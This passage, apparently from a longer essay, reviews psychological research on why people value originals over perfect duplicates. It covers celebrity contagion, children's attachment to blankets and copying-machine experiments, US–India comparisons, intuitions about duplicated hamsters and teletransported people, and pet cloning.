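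The value the sweater keeps after sterilising is no better evidence for contagion than for history, unless the contagion theory says in advance how much essence a given treatment should remove. Someone who thinks contagion explains the whole premium can fairly answer that sterilising removes only part of the essence. Rozin's participants did not want the disliked person's shirt even after it was washed, and anthropologists and psychologists commonly summarise the law of contagion as "once in contact, always in contact". But this answer uses contagion to explain both why cleaning lowers the sweater's value and why the sweater keeps most of it.

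The results for moving the sweater raise a similar problem. The 9.4 per cent may partly be noise, since 435 people were spread over at least six combinations of owner and treatment, and there may have been only about 70 in each. Smithsonian magazine infers that a despised person's essence is easier to get rid of than an admired person's. That may be right, but it would be surprising if handling by a few strangers did more than half as much as professional sterilisation to clean a villain's sweater and almost nothing to a film star's.

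### What people think rubs off

A sweater that a singer has worn contains some of her sweat, hair and skin. A fan could want these without believing in anything magical, and sterilising the sweater would remove or destroy much of what the fan wanted. This makes the result less strange, but also less useful for explaining why people prefer originals, since an atom-for-atom duplicate would have the same sweat in the same places. A fan who would turn down the duplicate must care about more than the residue, perhaps simply about where the sweat came from.

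People sometimes seem to expect physical contact to transfer more than sweat. Chan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Kramer and Block in which people believed they would perform better athletically if they used something a star athlete had touched. They seem to have believed that touch could transfer a quality, much as a heart transplant is sometimes believed to pass on the donor's character. But many athletes have talent, just as many people are mean or lucky, so an equally effective object from another star would do just as well.

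*Transforming Celebrity Objects* (Marchak and Hall, 2017) examined what people think happens to a celebrity's possession when it is changed. The results suggest that people believe in something like a residue, which stays in the parts the celebrity touched and does not spread to new ones. If a tailor put new sleeves on Kennedy's jacket, for example, people would not expect the sleeves to pick up any residue from the rest of the jacket. This is a bit surprising under Frazer's law, since one might expect an object that has taken on a person's essence to pass some of it to whatever touches it next.

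Contagion, the belief that touch transfers a person's essence to an object, may well be part of why people want Monroe's dresses but have little to do with why they want their own things back. Hood predicted, for example, that the owner of a wedding ring would accept repairs until none of the original gold remained. Any residue would have gone with the old gold, so she must be valuing something else. It is also unclear whose essence the ring would contain, since the owner herself has touched it most.

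Association and contagion may not be fully separate either. Chan and colleagues mention an argument by Fedotova and Rozin (2018) that picturing an object in contact with someone helps people associate the two. On this view, people would respond to touch because it makes the association vivid, even if nobody believed that anything had passed from the celebrity to the sweater. Sterilising the sweater could then lower bids by making the contact harder to picture.

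### Closeness without touch

Several findings resemble contagion even though they involve no physical contact. Kim and Kim's work suggests that adults find an object less desirable when it has been near a source of contamination without touching it. This finding is easy to reconcile with contagion because some diseases travel through the air, and people may overextend that knowledge as they do with touch.

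Physical contact doesn't easily explain why people value low serial numbers. The Beatles' *White Album* came in numbered sleeves, and low numbers have sold for more than high ones, even though there were about three million copies. Smith, Newman and Dhar argued in 2016 that people see an early number as closer in time to the artist. Chan and colleagues report that people preferred early numbers even when the level of physical contact was the same. Some of this could be because low numbers are easy to brag about and collectors know that other collectors want them. But if the researchers are right, people care about closeness to an object's origin, which can come from time as well as touch.

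Music is the most extreme case because there is no object to touch. Stavrova and colleagues found that people's evaluations of a piece of music can depend on its maker's intentions. They argue that this effect, like ordinary contagion, comes from a belief in transferred essence, and that people expect actual properties to be transferred. Unlike contagion by contact, the effect was not strongly related to disgust. The belief resembles that of the visitors who thought Grayson Perry's machine-woven tapestries contained something of him.

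One could conclude that contagion is a broader belief than Frazer thought, and that a person's essence can travel by touch, nearness, timing or intention. But this broader belief is very difficult to tell apart from an interest in history, because who made the tune, for what purpose, and how soon after the first pressing a record left the factory are all facts about the past. If essence follows all these facts, it adds little to an explanation that mentions only the facts. Alternatively, one could limit contagion to cases of touch, where evidence from sterilising gives it some independent support, and explain the serial numbers and the music by history or association. This explains less but is much easier to test.

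### The replication

Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no published direct replication of the 2011 experiments. They plan their own study as a registered report, so reviewers assess the method before anyone collects data and the results cannot affect acceptance. Chambers (2025), in *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*, announced the plan's acceptance in principle in May 2025. The results do not seem to have appeared yet. The tables and averages in the posted manuscript come from randomly generated answers, included only to show what the finished paper will look like.

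The researchers plan to recruit 1,200 Americans online and give everyone both of the first two experiments in random order. If the effects are as large as the original figures imply, 344 people would be enough to detect the main ones, but the researchers chose a much larger sample because published effects are often overestimates. They will call the replication successful if the results of both experiments are in the same direction as the originals, and mixed if only one is. They left out the priming experiment, and also the sterilised sweater, because it comes from the 2014 paper. One reviewer recommended against the replication because too few researchers had followed up celebrity contagion to justify the effort.

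A successful replication would show that people reliably care whether an admired celebrity wore the sweater, but not whether they value the physical contact or the history, since a sweater the celebrity wore has both. It also wouldn't show how widespread the reaction is, because all the participants will be American. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, American respondents valued objects tied to particular people more than Indian respondents did.

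The most interesting addition is a question about how much participants would like to meet the person on a video call, which Chan and colleagues will ask alongside how much they would like to hug the person or shake their hand. A video call involves no physical contact, so nothing can rub off. If people's answers about video calls follow the same pattern as their answers about hugs, the 2011 measure of contagion probably reflected a wish to be close to people they like. If the value people place on the gloves correlates with their answers about hugs but not about video calls, there would be better reason to think that touch itself matters.

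## Is the preference learned? Evidence from children and across cultures

Adults may prefer originals partly because everyone around them does. Someone who bids for a film star's sweater has had decades to learn how much such things sell for, and that museums display originals while gift shops sell copies. If the preference is only a market convention, children should lack it until they know something about markets, and it should be weak or absent where people follow other conventions. If three-year-olds had it too, and researchers found it in every culture they studied, the preference would be hard to explain as a convention.

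Even if the preference appears in toddlers and across cultures, it could be learned. Children learn a great deal before they are three, and people everywhere may learn the same thing if their early lives are alike in the relevant way. But finding it in toddlers would count against the sceptic's explanation, which relies on resale, scarcity and status, because toddlers know very little about those.

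### The copying machine

The best-known experiment on children is Hood and Bloom's *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008). They showed children aged three to six two boxes fitted with wires and lights. An experimenter put an object into one box and switched it on, and a few seconds later the other box seemed to start up by itself. The experimenter then opened both boxes to show two matching objects. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* explains that the apparatus was a conjurer's cabinet, and that an accomplice behind a screen had slipped in a replica. The children seem to have believed that the machine copied objects. In *Essentialism* (2012), Hood recalls that they compared it to a copying machine without prompting.

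The experimenter copied a "stretchy man" toy that belonged to the laboratory and let each child choose either the original or the duplicate. *Significant Objects Meme (18)* (Glenn, 2010) quotes the science journalist Jonah Lehrer, who reports that 43 children chose the duplicate 62 per cent of the time and says that they preferred it. But if each child chose once, only about 27 children chose the duplicate, and 43 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly roughly one time in eight, so it is safer to say that the children had nothing against copies.

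The children had also brought something from home. Those with an attachment object, such as a blanket or soft toy they took to bed every night, brought that, and the others brought a toy they liked. Gelman and Echelbarger (2019) report in *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion* that children with an ordinary toy tended to choose the duplicate, presumably because it was new and had just come from an amazing machine. Children with an attachment object strongly preferred the original.

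Some of the children refused to put their attachment object in the machine, but accounts differ on how many. The University of Bristol says a quarter refused, and that most of those who agreed wanted the original back. Lehrer says four refused, which would be a quarter if about 16 children had brought attachment objects. Gelman and Echelbarger write that most refused, which fits neither figure. A refusal is hard to interpret, because a child who would be happy with a copy might still refuse if she thought the machine could hurt her bear. The choices of the children who agreed are better evidence.

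Those children had some reason to be cautious too. Hood acknowledges that the laboratory had no replicas of toys from home. The children had to assume that the machine had made a duplicate and choose without examining it. A child who has slept with the same rabbit for three years knows its smell very well and might not trust a machine to reproduce it. Gelman and Echelbarger quote a parenting website that advises buying an identical spare and regularly swapping the two, or the child will notice that the spare smells and feels wrong.

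The comparison with ordinary toys partly addresses this worry. A child also loses something if the machine botches a copy of her favourite truck, yet most children in that group seem to have taken the risk. But the experimenters did not assign children to the groups at random. Perhaps children who become attached to blankets are more cautious in general, although they did not mind taking a copy of the experimenter's toy.

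The experiment gives much clearer evidence about the market's role. Resale value and status can't explain why these children wanted their own toys, because a chewed toy rabbit offers neither. Comfort and familiarity might explain a good deal of the preference.

### A worn toy and a new one

Gelman and Davidson (2016), in *Young children's preference for unique owned objects*, asked 36 three-year-olds to choose between an old, visibly used toy and a new, more attractive one of the same type. In some pairs the old toy was the child's own, and in others the child had never seen either toy. The children preferred the old toy only when it was theirs. When they chose for the researcher, they did not expect the researcher to share their preference.

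These children seem to have understood that their own toy was special *to them*. If they had learned a general rule that old things are precious, or that originals are better than replacements, they should have applied it to the unfamiliar toys and expected the researcher to follow it too. An art buyer, by contrast, usually thinks the original is worth more to everybody.

The result supports Hood and Bloom's, but it is not a direct replication. The child could see which toy was which, and the new one presumably smelled different, so the experiment doesn't test a preference between perfect duplicates. It does show that children often want the particular thing they already have, even when the new one looks better.

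It is less clear what makes that thing special. In *Representing individual properties throughout development*, Mattos (2022) argues that ownership is unlikely to be the reason, because the children in these experiments did not prefer every toy they owned. A shared past can't be enough by itself either, since a child has some past with each of her toys. Gelman and Davidson found that children were more attached to toys they slept with, but Mattos points out that children may take a toy to bed because they already love it.

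Alternatively, the child may think the toy contains something of herself. Gelman and Echelbarger describe a 2015 study by Diesendruck and Perez in which children who had received feedback that raised their self-worth became more willing to part with a favourite object, but not with ordinary objects. Children were also more willing to lend the favourite to a morally bad character after a thorough cleaning had removed traces of themselves. The cleaning seems to work like sterilising the celebrity's sweater, except that the traces removed are the child's own. But the first result could simply mean that a child who feels good about herself needs less comfort.

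### Mine and yours

Valuing one of two matching objects over the other requires keeping track of which is which, and children can do this early. In a task that Gelman and Echelbarger review, a researcher laid out three objects, said "this is yours", "this is mine" and "look at this", and then shuffled them. By age three, children could point out which object was theirs and which was the researcher's, even when all three were identical or their own was a plain bit of wood beside two colourful toys. Children did not keep track of an object in this way when the researcher called it "a sarn" instead of saying whose it was.

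In another version, the researcher pretended to put a pencil mark on the underside of one of two identical discs, told the child that this disc was hers, and spun both on a covered turntable so that she could no longer track it. Children as young as three looked for the mark, although in some cases there was none. Like the woman with the mixed-up rings, they apparently assumed that one of the discs was still theirs even though they could see no difference between the two.

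Preschoolers apply the same idea to other people's property. Ori Friedman's group found that they think it is fine for someone to take his own object and leave an identical one for a peer, but not to take the peer's object and leave his own. The group also asked which of two matching toys a teacher should give a child who had recently played with one of them. Participants were more likely to pick that toy if the child owned it than if the teacher did. A rule against leaving people worse off would not explain these answers, because everybody ends up with the same kind of object. Children seem to think an owner has a right to one particular thing.

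That belief is about rights, though, and someone can respect a right without valuing the object. *Mine is better than yours* (2018) provides evidence that children can track who owns what without valuing their own things more for being theirs. Researchers gave each child a toy at random. Typically developing children favoured their toy and seldom traded it, while autistic children often traded theirs for one they liked better, though both groups tracked ownership very accurately. *Exploring the influence of ownership history on object valuation in typical development* reports that autistic children also did not value their own toys above identical copies.

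This second paper's own experiments extended the finding to other people's possessions. The first involved 17 autistic children and 18 younger, typically developing children with similar vocabularies. The typically developing children put a higher value on things with famous owners, while the autistic children went by material qualities such as rarity. Autistic adults did value famous people's belongings highly, so the researchers suggest that interest in ownership history develops later in autism. The samples are small, but the pattern is a problem for the idea that anyone who can tell two individuals apart will automatically come to prefer one.

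### Things that belonged to the Queen

In their second study, Hood and Bloom told children of about six that a metal goblet was special, either because it was silver or because it had once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. (Gelman and Echelbarger describe the object as a spoon.) The machine then appeared to copy it. Children thought the duplicate silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but they often valued the Queen's goblet more than its copy.

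The silver goblet is a good control because a perfect copy of something silver is also silver, and the children seem to have understood this. If they had distrusted the machine, they should have valued the silver copy less too. So they preferred an original whose past involved the Queen, rather than originals in general.

The goblet, however, is weaker evidence about learning than the blanket. British six-year-olds have heard a lot about the Queen, and the experimenter had just said that her ownership made the goblet special. They may simply have learned that royal things cost more.

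In *How much are Harry Potter's glasses worth?*, Gelman, Frazier and colleagues (2015) asked 151 people, from four-year-olds to adults, how much people would pay for various objects. Gelman and Echelbarger report that by the age of five, children consistently priced celebrity possessions above their ordinary counterparts. On average, children thought people would pay $98 for a flag pin belonging to the experimenter's father and $62,657 for one belonging to President Obama. A few very large answers could produce an average that high, so it is better evidence of which pin children thought was worth more than of how much more.

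Researchers disagree about how much children of this age know about markets. Smith, Applin and colleagues (2021) note that explicit reasoning about how demand affects value appears to develop late. But *Will she give you two cookies for one chocolate?* cites a 2019 study in which five-year-olds used supply and demand to judge how desirable something was. So some of the children who priced the flag pins may have been reasoning about buyers. They probably weren't thinking about scarcity in general, since *Exploring the influence of ownership history* cites research in which children aged four to twelve rarely preferred scarce items to plentiful ones.

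A famous owner isn't necessary either. Mattos describes a 2019 study by Pesowski and Friedman in which children aged four to seven preferred an object to a newer replica if a robot had made it or if it came from a castle, but not if its past was mundane, such as coming from a shop. It is hard to see what personal essence a robot would leave behind. The children seem to have cared about an interesting past, as the historical explanation predicts, although they may also have just thought that things made by robots are cooler.

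*Investigating children's valuation of authentic and inauthentic objects* (Hartley, Colbourne and colleagues, 2025) tested contact more directly with children aged five to eleven. Physical contact with a famously bad owner lowered an object's value, but whether a famously good owner had worn the object made no significant difference. Adults in the sweater experiments, by contrast, wanted an admired celebrity's sweater more if the celebrity had worn it. Children may therefore start with something like a fear of contamination and only later come to think that contact transfers good qualities too. Hartley and colleagues also found that sensitivity to both contact and ownership history increased with age, as one would expect if children learn at least part of the pattern.

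The findings about villains are less consistent. *Exploring the influence of ownership history* reported that typically developing children valued things like Darth Vader's helmet above the belongings of non-famous people, but Hartley and colleagues found that attractive objects lost value if their owner was famously bad. An owner's fame may raise an object's value for children while wickedness lowers it, with the net effect depending on the object. Many of the owners were also fictional, so a child who values Darth Vader's helmet may just be playing along with the story.

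### The order in which the pattern appears

*Developmental Changes in Judgments of Authentic Objects* (Frazier and Gelman, 2009) compared 112 children with 119 college students. Participants saw pairs of photographs and said which object belonged in a museum and which one they would want to have. The answers to the two questions differed at every age, so children were not just choosing their favourites for the museum. Older children chose a wider range of objects for the museum, as the table shows. The table also includes *Attachment to inanimate objects and early childcare*, a twin study in which mothers reported that only five children had an attachment object at age five but not at age three.

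| Approximate age | What children do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | Become attached to a particular blanket or toy | *Attachment to inanimate objects and early childcare* |
| 2 to 4 | Like best whichever of three identical objects they have just heard is theirs | Gelman and Echelbarger |
| 3 | Prefer their own worn toy to a smarter new one | Gelman and Davidson |
| 3 to 5 (preschool) | Say that things linked to famous people belong in a museum | Frazier and Gelman |
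| 5 | Put higher prices on celebrities' possessions | Gelman and Echelbarger |
| 5 | Prefer a toy they made to an identical one | Mattos |
| 5 to 6 (kindergarten) | Say that original creations, such as the first teddy bear, belong in a museum | Frazier and Gelman |
| 6 to 7 | Value the Queen's possession above a perfect copy | Hood and Bloom |
| 9 to 10 (fourth grade) | Say that objects with personal associations belong in a museum | Frazier and Gelman |

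These ages come from different tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. A child might value her grandfather's baseball glove long before she thinks a museum should have it. Still, the preference for one's own things seems to come first, and it comes before children could know much about what originals sell for. An interest in famous people's belongings follows soon afterwards, and what children have heard from adults could explain much more of that interest than of the earlier preference.

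Respect for creative achievement seems to come later still. Young children in the pricing study valued celebrities' possessions above original creations, even where adults thought the two were worth the same. Gelman and colleagues suggest that contact with a special person may be the basis for valuing authentic objects. That is possible, but children may also just find Harry Potter more interesting than the person who sewed the first teddy bear.

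Children's reasons for objecting to forgeries point the same way. *How Children's Mentalistic Theory Widens their Conception of Pictorial Possibilities* describes interviews with 30 children, ten each aged five, eight and ten. All of them said that a fake was less valuable than an original, but they had already heard that the picture lost its value when people discovered it was forged, so that answer is weak evidence of their own views. Their explanations are more informative. All ten five-year-olds said that faking is wrong because copying what others made is cheating. None of them said that a forger fails to prove his own ability and creativity, but three of the eight-year-olds and four of the ten-year-olds did. People may therefore learn Dutton's idea that a forgery misrepresents an achievement, even if the attachment to a blanket is not learned.

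By the age of seven to nine, children also respond when an object's supposed history turns out to be false. In *Children's reasoning about violations of authenticity*, 64 children rated everyday objects before and after hearing about the objects' pasts, and again after learning that what they had heard was a lie or a mistake. Their ratings and explanations showed that they were sensitive to both lies and mistakes.

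Several laboratories have found related effects with toys, prices and museums, so the general claim that children care about objects' histories does not depend on one experiment. The specific claim that they turn down a perfect duplicate of an attachment object depends much more on Hood and Bloom's small sample. It would be useful to repeat the study with a few hundred children and let some of them handle a convincing duplicate before choosing.

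### Where children sleep

The children in most of these studies were American or British, and even attachment to a blanket varies across cultures. Gelman and Echelbarger cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of middle-class American children have an attachment object, and Hood says about three in four children start off with one. He thinks children start the habit to soothe themselves when their parents put them to sleep alone, which in the West usually happens between the ages of one and two. In the Far East, he says, children sleep with their parents for much longer and have fewer attachment objects.

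So whether a child has a treasured blanket depends partly on local custom, but this doesn't show that attachment to particular people and things does too. A child who sleeps beside her mother may have less need for a particular blanket because she has her mother, and she would hardly accept a duplicate of her. On this view, custom changes which particular people and things a child comes to need.

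### Sweaters and moon rocks in two countries

The best cross-cultural evidence about perfect duplicates comes from adults. Nathalia Gjersoe, George Newman and colleagues recruited 241 people online in the United States and India for *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (2014). Participants imagined that physicists had built a machine that could copy anything, and saw a picture of an object in one pod and its duplicate in another. Each participant judged one object: a famous artist's painting, a sweater that had belonged to John F. Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock.

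The researchers stated the original's market value, which was $1 million for the painting and $10,000 for the rest. Participants then said what the original and the duplicate were each worth, how much they would like to own each one, and whether each belonged in a museum. The researchers combined the three answers into a score out of 100.

| Object | Americans: original | Americans: duplicate | Indians: original | Indians: duplicate |
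|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Painting | 75.8 | 38.5 | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

Americans and Indians both clearly preferred the real bone and the real moon rock, by margins that did not differ significantly. Americans valued the original sweater 50 points above the duplicate, while Indians valued it only 11 points above, a difference that could have been chance. Both groups preferred the original painting, but Americans by a much larger margin.

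Because Indian participants might not have known or cared about Kennedy, the researchers ran a follow-up with 609 new people in which the sweater belonged to each participant's favourite living celebrity. They also set the value of every original at $10,000 and asked only about monetary value. This time Indians clearly valued the original sweater more than the duplicate. Only about 30 Indians had judged the sweater in the first experiment, which could easily have missed a modest preference. But the premiums for the original sweater and painting were again larger among Americans, while those for the bone and the moon rock again did not differ significantly between the two countries.

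A difference in what a dollar buys can't easily explain this, because it should have affected the moon rock as well. Gjersoe and colleagues conclude that Americans put more value on objects connected with particular people because their culture is more individualistic. But they did not measure how individualistic the participants were, and the two countries differ in many other ways. They also mention a leading dealer in celebrity memorabilia who finds less interest in such things in Eastern countries. A sceptic who explains the preference by market convention would predict the same results if Americans are more used to hearing that film stars' clothes sell for thousands.

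The individualism explanation also fits the sweater better than the painting. If Indians cared less about the artist as an individual, we might expect them to value the original less than Americans did. They did, but only by 6 points. The larger difference was in the duplicate, which they valued 18 points more. Perhaps they thought, as Currie does, that a perfect copy preserves most of what is good about a painting.

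### Why stronger contagion doesn't mean a higher price

These results count against the idea that contagion is the main reason people value celebrities' belongings. Beliefs about contamination are, if anything, stronger in India. Gjersoe and colleagues cite research by Hejmadi, Rozin and Siegal, who found that Hindu children of four and five were more sensitive than American children to physical and spiritual contagion, and thought it harder to remove. In the transplant study by Meyer and colleagues, Americans worried mainly about internal organs such as hearts, but Indians were also concerned about skin grafts and even pacemakers. Yet the Indian participants put a smaller premium on a celebrity's sweater than the Americans did, and if contagion explained that premium, theirs should have been larger.

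A defender of contagion could reply that people may believe a person's essence transfers to an object without wanting it to. Someone with strict ideas about purity may dislike wearing anything another person has worn, however admirable that person is. This reply is reasonable for sweaters, and it would fit the children who were put off by a villain's touch but indifferent to a hero's. It works less well for the painting, because nobody has to wear it. It also means that contagion can't be the whole explanation, since we would still need to know why some people want a celebrity's essence and others don't.

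The moon rock is a further difficulty because it never belonged to anyone. Both groups valued the original about 30 points above an identical rock made in a machine. For Americans, this premium was more than half as large as the one they put on the painting. Having come from the moon was apparently enough to make the original more valuable, although the researchers had also just told everyone that the real rock was worth $10,000.

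The copying-machine results are good evidence that the preference for originals is not limited to the West and that its strength depends on the kind of object, but they don't establish that people in every culture share it. The adults who judged the copying machine were internet users in two countries that have museums and auction houses, whereas psychologists have tested beliefs about animal kinds in places as different as the Peruvian highlands and a fishing village in Madagascar. The preference could still be a market convention that has spread to India, at least for moon rocks and dinosaur bones.

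### The rebuilt shrine at Ise

In these experiments, the researchers told participants which object was the original. Outside the laboratory, people can disagree about which one is. At Ise in Japan, carpenters rebuild the main halls of the country's most revered Shinto shrine every twenty years. The custom dates from the seventh century, with a long interruption during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The carpenters build the new halls from fresh cypress on an empty plot beside the old ones. Priests then carry the shrine's sacred objects across, and workers take down the old halls and send much of the timber to other shrines. The most recent rebuilding was in 2013.

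The owner of Hood's ring accepts one small repair after another, but the old and new halls stand side by side for a time, so by Xu and Carey's spatial test they must be two buildings. Someone who identifies a building with its timber will say that the present halls date from 2013, while someone who identifies it with its form, site and rites may say that the shrine is well over a thousand years old, and neither is wrong about what the carpenters did.

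Disagreements of this kind caused practical problems for the World Heritage list. Its early guidelines based a site's authenticity on its design, materials, workmanship and setting, and critics thought this suited European stone better than timber buildings that need regular renewal. In 1994 conservation specialists meeting in Nara, Japan, drew up the Nara Document on Authenticity. It accepts that judgements of authenticity may differ between cultures, and even within one, and rejects fixed criteria. It also lets assessors consider a site's use, traditions, techniques and spirit alongside its materials.

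Ise and the Nara Document show that institutions differ over what makes a building the same one, but they are not experiments on what ordinary people value. The Japanese also care about originals. At Hōryū-ji, a temple near Nara with some of the oldest wooden buildings in the world, restorers keep as much of the ancient timber as they can. Even at Ise, the same sacred mirror, which represents the sun goddess, moves to the new hall every twenty years. People who revere the shrine can care a great deal about one particular thing and its past without thinking that the timber is that thing. They may learn from their culture mainly which objects to treat this way and which changes those objects can survive.

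## Can a loved animal or person be replaced?

A woman who turned down an atom-for-atom duplicate of her dog might doubt that the duplicate would remember her, a reason that wouldn't apply to a wedding ring. If that were her only reason, she would not be attached to the original as such. She would want a dog with those memories and that temperament, and she would accept the duplicate once convinced that it had them. Philosophers who write about love disagree about whether she should accept it. To interpret a refusal like hers, it helps to know first what people think a duplicate would remember.

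### The duplicated hamster

*Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom, 2012) reports an experiment with five- and six-year-olds that used a copying machine like the one that had seemed to duplicate children's blankets. Hood describes the procedure in HuffPost. The children first watched the machine copy toys. They then met a live hamster and were told that it had a marble in its stomach, a blue heart and a broken back tooth, none of which they could see. To give the hamster something to remember, the experimenters whispered the child's name in its ear, showed it a drawing the child had just made, and asked the child to tickle it. After the machine had run, there was a hamster in each of two boxes, the second a sibling from the same litter. The experimenters then asked the child whether each hamster had the three physical features and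 remembered the three events.

Across the five studies, about a third of the children said that the machine had failed and that the second hamster had none of the first one's properties. The rest thought the machine had copied properties, but more often physical features than memories. Scientific American's *Children's Intuitions on Mind-Body Dualism Emerge Early* reports that about half of the children believed the hamsters would not share memories. This rose to about 70 per cent when the experimenters introduced the original hamster as Dax.

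Hood concludes that children of this age already believe in unique individuals and in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. One objection is that only the first hamster had been through those events. He answers that the children did not show the same bias when the machine copied a video camera, so they don't assume that traces of past events can't be copied.

The camera is a good control, but it leaves a problem with the word "remember". A camera can hold a recording that another camera made, but a hamster that has never been tickled can't, strictly speaking, remember being tickled, even if its brain is in the same state as that of a hamster that was. Someone who thinks that minds are entirely physical could therefore give the "dualist" answer. The children may also not have known that memories depend on the brain. A child who knows that teeth are part of the body, but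 has no idea where memories are, would expect the machine to copy the tooth and be unsure about the rest.

### What adults expect of a copy

In *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, Forstmann and Burgmer (2015) found much the same pattern in adults, who know about brains. Participants read about scientists using a device on a laboratory hamster called Jimmy. The device scans an object and rebuilds it molecule for molecule, with "a 100% success rate". Participants then rated whether six physical and six mental properties applied to the resulting hamster, from 1 (definitely no) through 4 (undecided) to 7 (definitely yes). Several of the mental properties, such as being afraid of a cruel intern and feeling at home in the lab, did not involve remembering an event.

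| What came out of the machine | Physical properties | Mental properties |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate hamster, with names for both animals | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Duplicate hamster, no names | 5.63 | 4.45 |
| Duplicate of a human scientist | 6.26 | 4.92 |
| Duplicate robot | 5.93 | 5.94 |
| Single hamster, destroyed and rebuilt from new molecules | 6.15 | 5.30 |
| Single hamster, taken apart and rebuilt from its own molecules | 6.47 | 6.10 |

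The robot's "mental" properties included its programming, and people expected the machine to copy these as well as it copied the robot's body. So participants did not simply give lower ratings to anything psychological-sounding about a duplicate. But the average ratings for the duplicate hamsters were close to "undecided", so these adults were unsure whether the copy would have Jimmy's mind rather than convinced that it wouldn't. Their ratings were also only weakly related to how strongly they agreed, for example, that minds can exist without bodies.

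Many of them evidently also doubted the machine's accuracy. Only about 30 per cent of the first group gave the original and the duplicate equal physical ratings, as the instructions implied they should. But even those who did rated the duplicate's mental properties more than a point lower than the original's, so doubts about accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

The last two rows of the table are particularly relevant to the essence explanation. Molecules of the same sort are all alike, so using new molecules instead of old ones should make no difference to a hamster's fears. Participants thought it made some difference. Someone who cares only about history could say that the reassembled hamster has a better claim to *be* Jimmy, but would have no reason to expect it to be more afraid of the intern. Forstmann and Burgmer infer that people think of the mind as an essence attached to an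 animal's own matter. The effect was modest, but it also appeared among people who gave the hamster the highest possible physical ratings, so it doesn't seem to come from a belief that reassembly is more accurate.

Across the studies, people gave the rebuilt hamster a higher mental rating when the original was gone (5.30) than when it was still in the other box (3.91 with names, 4.45 without). If they thought that copying a body leaves the mind behind, the original's survival should not matter. They may instead think of Jimmy's fears and memories as belonging to Jimmy, and attribute them to whichever hamster has the best claim to be him. This interpretation is tentative because the studies were separate and had different participants.

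Research on dualism has since found that people also distinguish between parts of the mind. In *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions*, which included questions about copied bodies, participants thought a duplicate of a person's body was less likely to keep the person's thoughts than their emotions and actions. If people believed a soul stays with the original, we would expect them to think the emotions stay with it.

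A preference for an original animal is harder to interpret than a preference for an original ring. People who doubt that a copy of their dog would recognise them have an ordinary reason to refuse it. To find out whether people care about the individual dog, an experimenter would have to study those who fully accept that the copy has the same mind.

### One man on two planets

Stories about duplicated people usually say or imply that the copy thinks and feels like the original. Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, told 50 people about Derek, who steps into a teletransporter at home on Earth. One figure steps out on Venus, where Derek's wife hugs him, and at the same moment another steps out on Mars, where Derek's mother hugs him. Nobody is left on Earth. Seventy per cent said that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother. In a second experiment, surgeons put half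 of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies, and 73 per cent gave the same answer.

Taken literally, these answers contradict themselves. If Derek is both the man on Venus and the man on Mars, then by the transitivity of identity, the man on Venus is the man on Mars. But there are two men, and each can act independently. Weaver and Turri conclude that people's everyday concept of a person does not restrict a person to one place at a time.

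De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, dispute this. They suggest that "both" may mean that each man would be Derek if the other were not around. To test how people choose when the candidates are not equal, they asked participants to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them. When the original was still alive and the story did not describe the copy's point of view, 87 per cent said they were the original, 13 per cent said they were both, and nobody chose the copy alone.

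They also tested whether people who say "both" really mean it. In a version of the Derek story in which both men come home in the evening, they asked who could get into bed with Derek's wife. Fifty-seven per cent said both men could, while 62 per cent of a separate group said both men were Derek. This small drop gives little support to the idea that people change their minds when they think about practical consequences. A more persuasive experiment asked participants to imagine being in two houses at once. Only 26 per cent said they had pictured two consciousnesses. The others had pictured a single one, which might, for example, flip between the scenes, yet most still agreed that they were in both places. So a person can say "both" without having a concept of identity that allows one man to be two.

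These results fit the ring case quite well. People pick an original with a longer past if there is one. If two copies have equal claims, people have no reason to prefer either, so they accept both. De Freitas and Rips mention a related study in which people imagined splitting into two, and most divided $100,000 evenly between the copies.

People's answers also depend heavily on how the story is told. When Weaver and Turri's Derek teletransported only to Venus, 86 per cent of participants said that it was Derek who hugged his wife. When De Freitas and Rips's scientists killed the original and woke the copy, only 11 per cent said that they were now the copy and 13 per cent that they were both. In each story one body disappears and a matching one appears, but Derek's story describes a journey rather than a killing, and participants were judging a stranger rather than themselves. Whether people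 would accept a duplicate of a husband or a child is likely to depend on such details too.

### Cloned pets

Pet owners can already pay for a clone, which sounds like a duplicate. A company stores some of the pet's DNA, joins it to a donor egg to create an embryo, and implants the embryo in a surrogate mother (Fortune, 2018). The first cloned dog, an Afghan hound called Snuppy, was born in South Korea in 2005. By 2018, the Sooam Biotech Research Foundation in South Korea charged $100,000 for a dog, while Viagen in Texas charged $50,000 for a dog and $25,000 for a cat.

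Viagen now charges about $50,000 to clone a dog or cat and $85,000 to clone a horse, according to Dallas Innovates. Colossal Biosciences, a company best known for trying to bring back extinct species, acquired Viagen in November 2025. Viagen will continue to clone pets as a subsidiary, according to SynBioBeta's *Colossal Biosciences Acquires Viagen, the Leader in Animal Cloning* (2025).

A clone is not a perfect duplicate. It shares the dead animal's genes, as an identical twin would, but it grows in a different womb, starts life as a newborn and has never met the owner. *You can clone your pet—but it won't have the same personality* (Balzer Vigil, 2026) reports that scientists have done only small studies of how clones behave, and none comparing cloned cats with their originals. In a 2025 study of miniature pigs, activity levels were consistent among clones of the same animal, but boldness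 was not. A 2017 study found that cloned puppies' temperaments changed less between two ages than other puppies' did, but it compared each puppy with its younger self, which tells us little about how closely a clone resembles the original dog.

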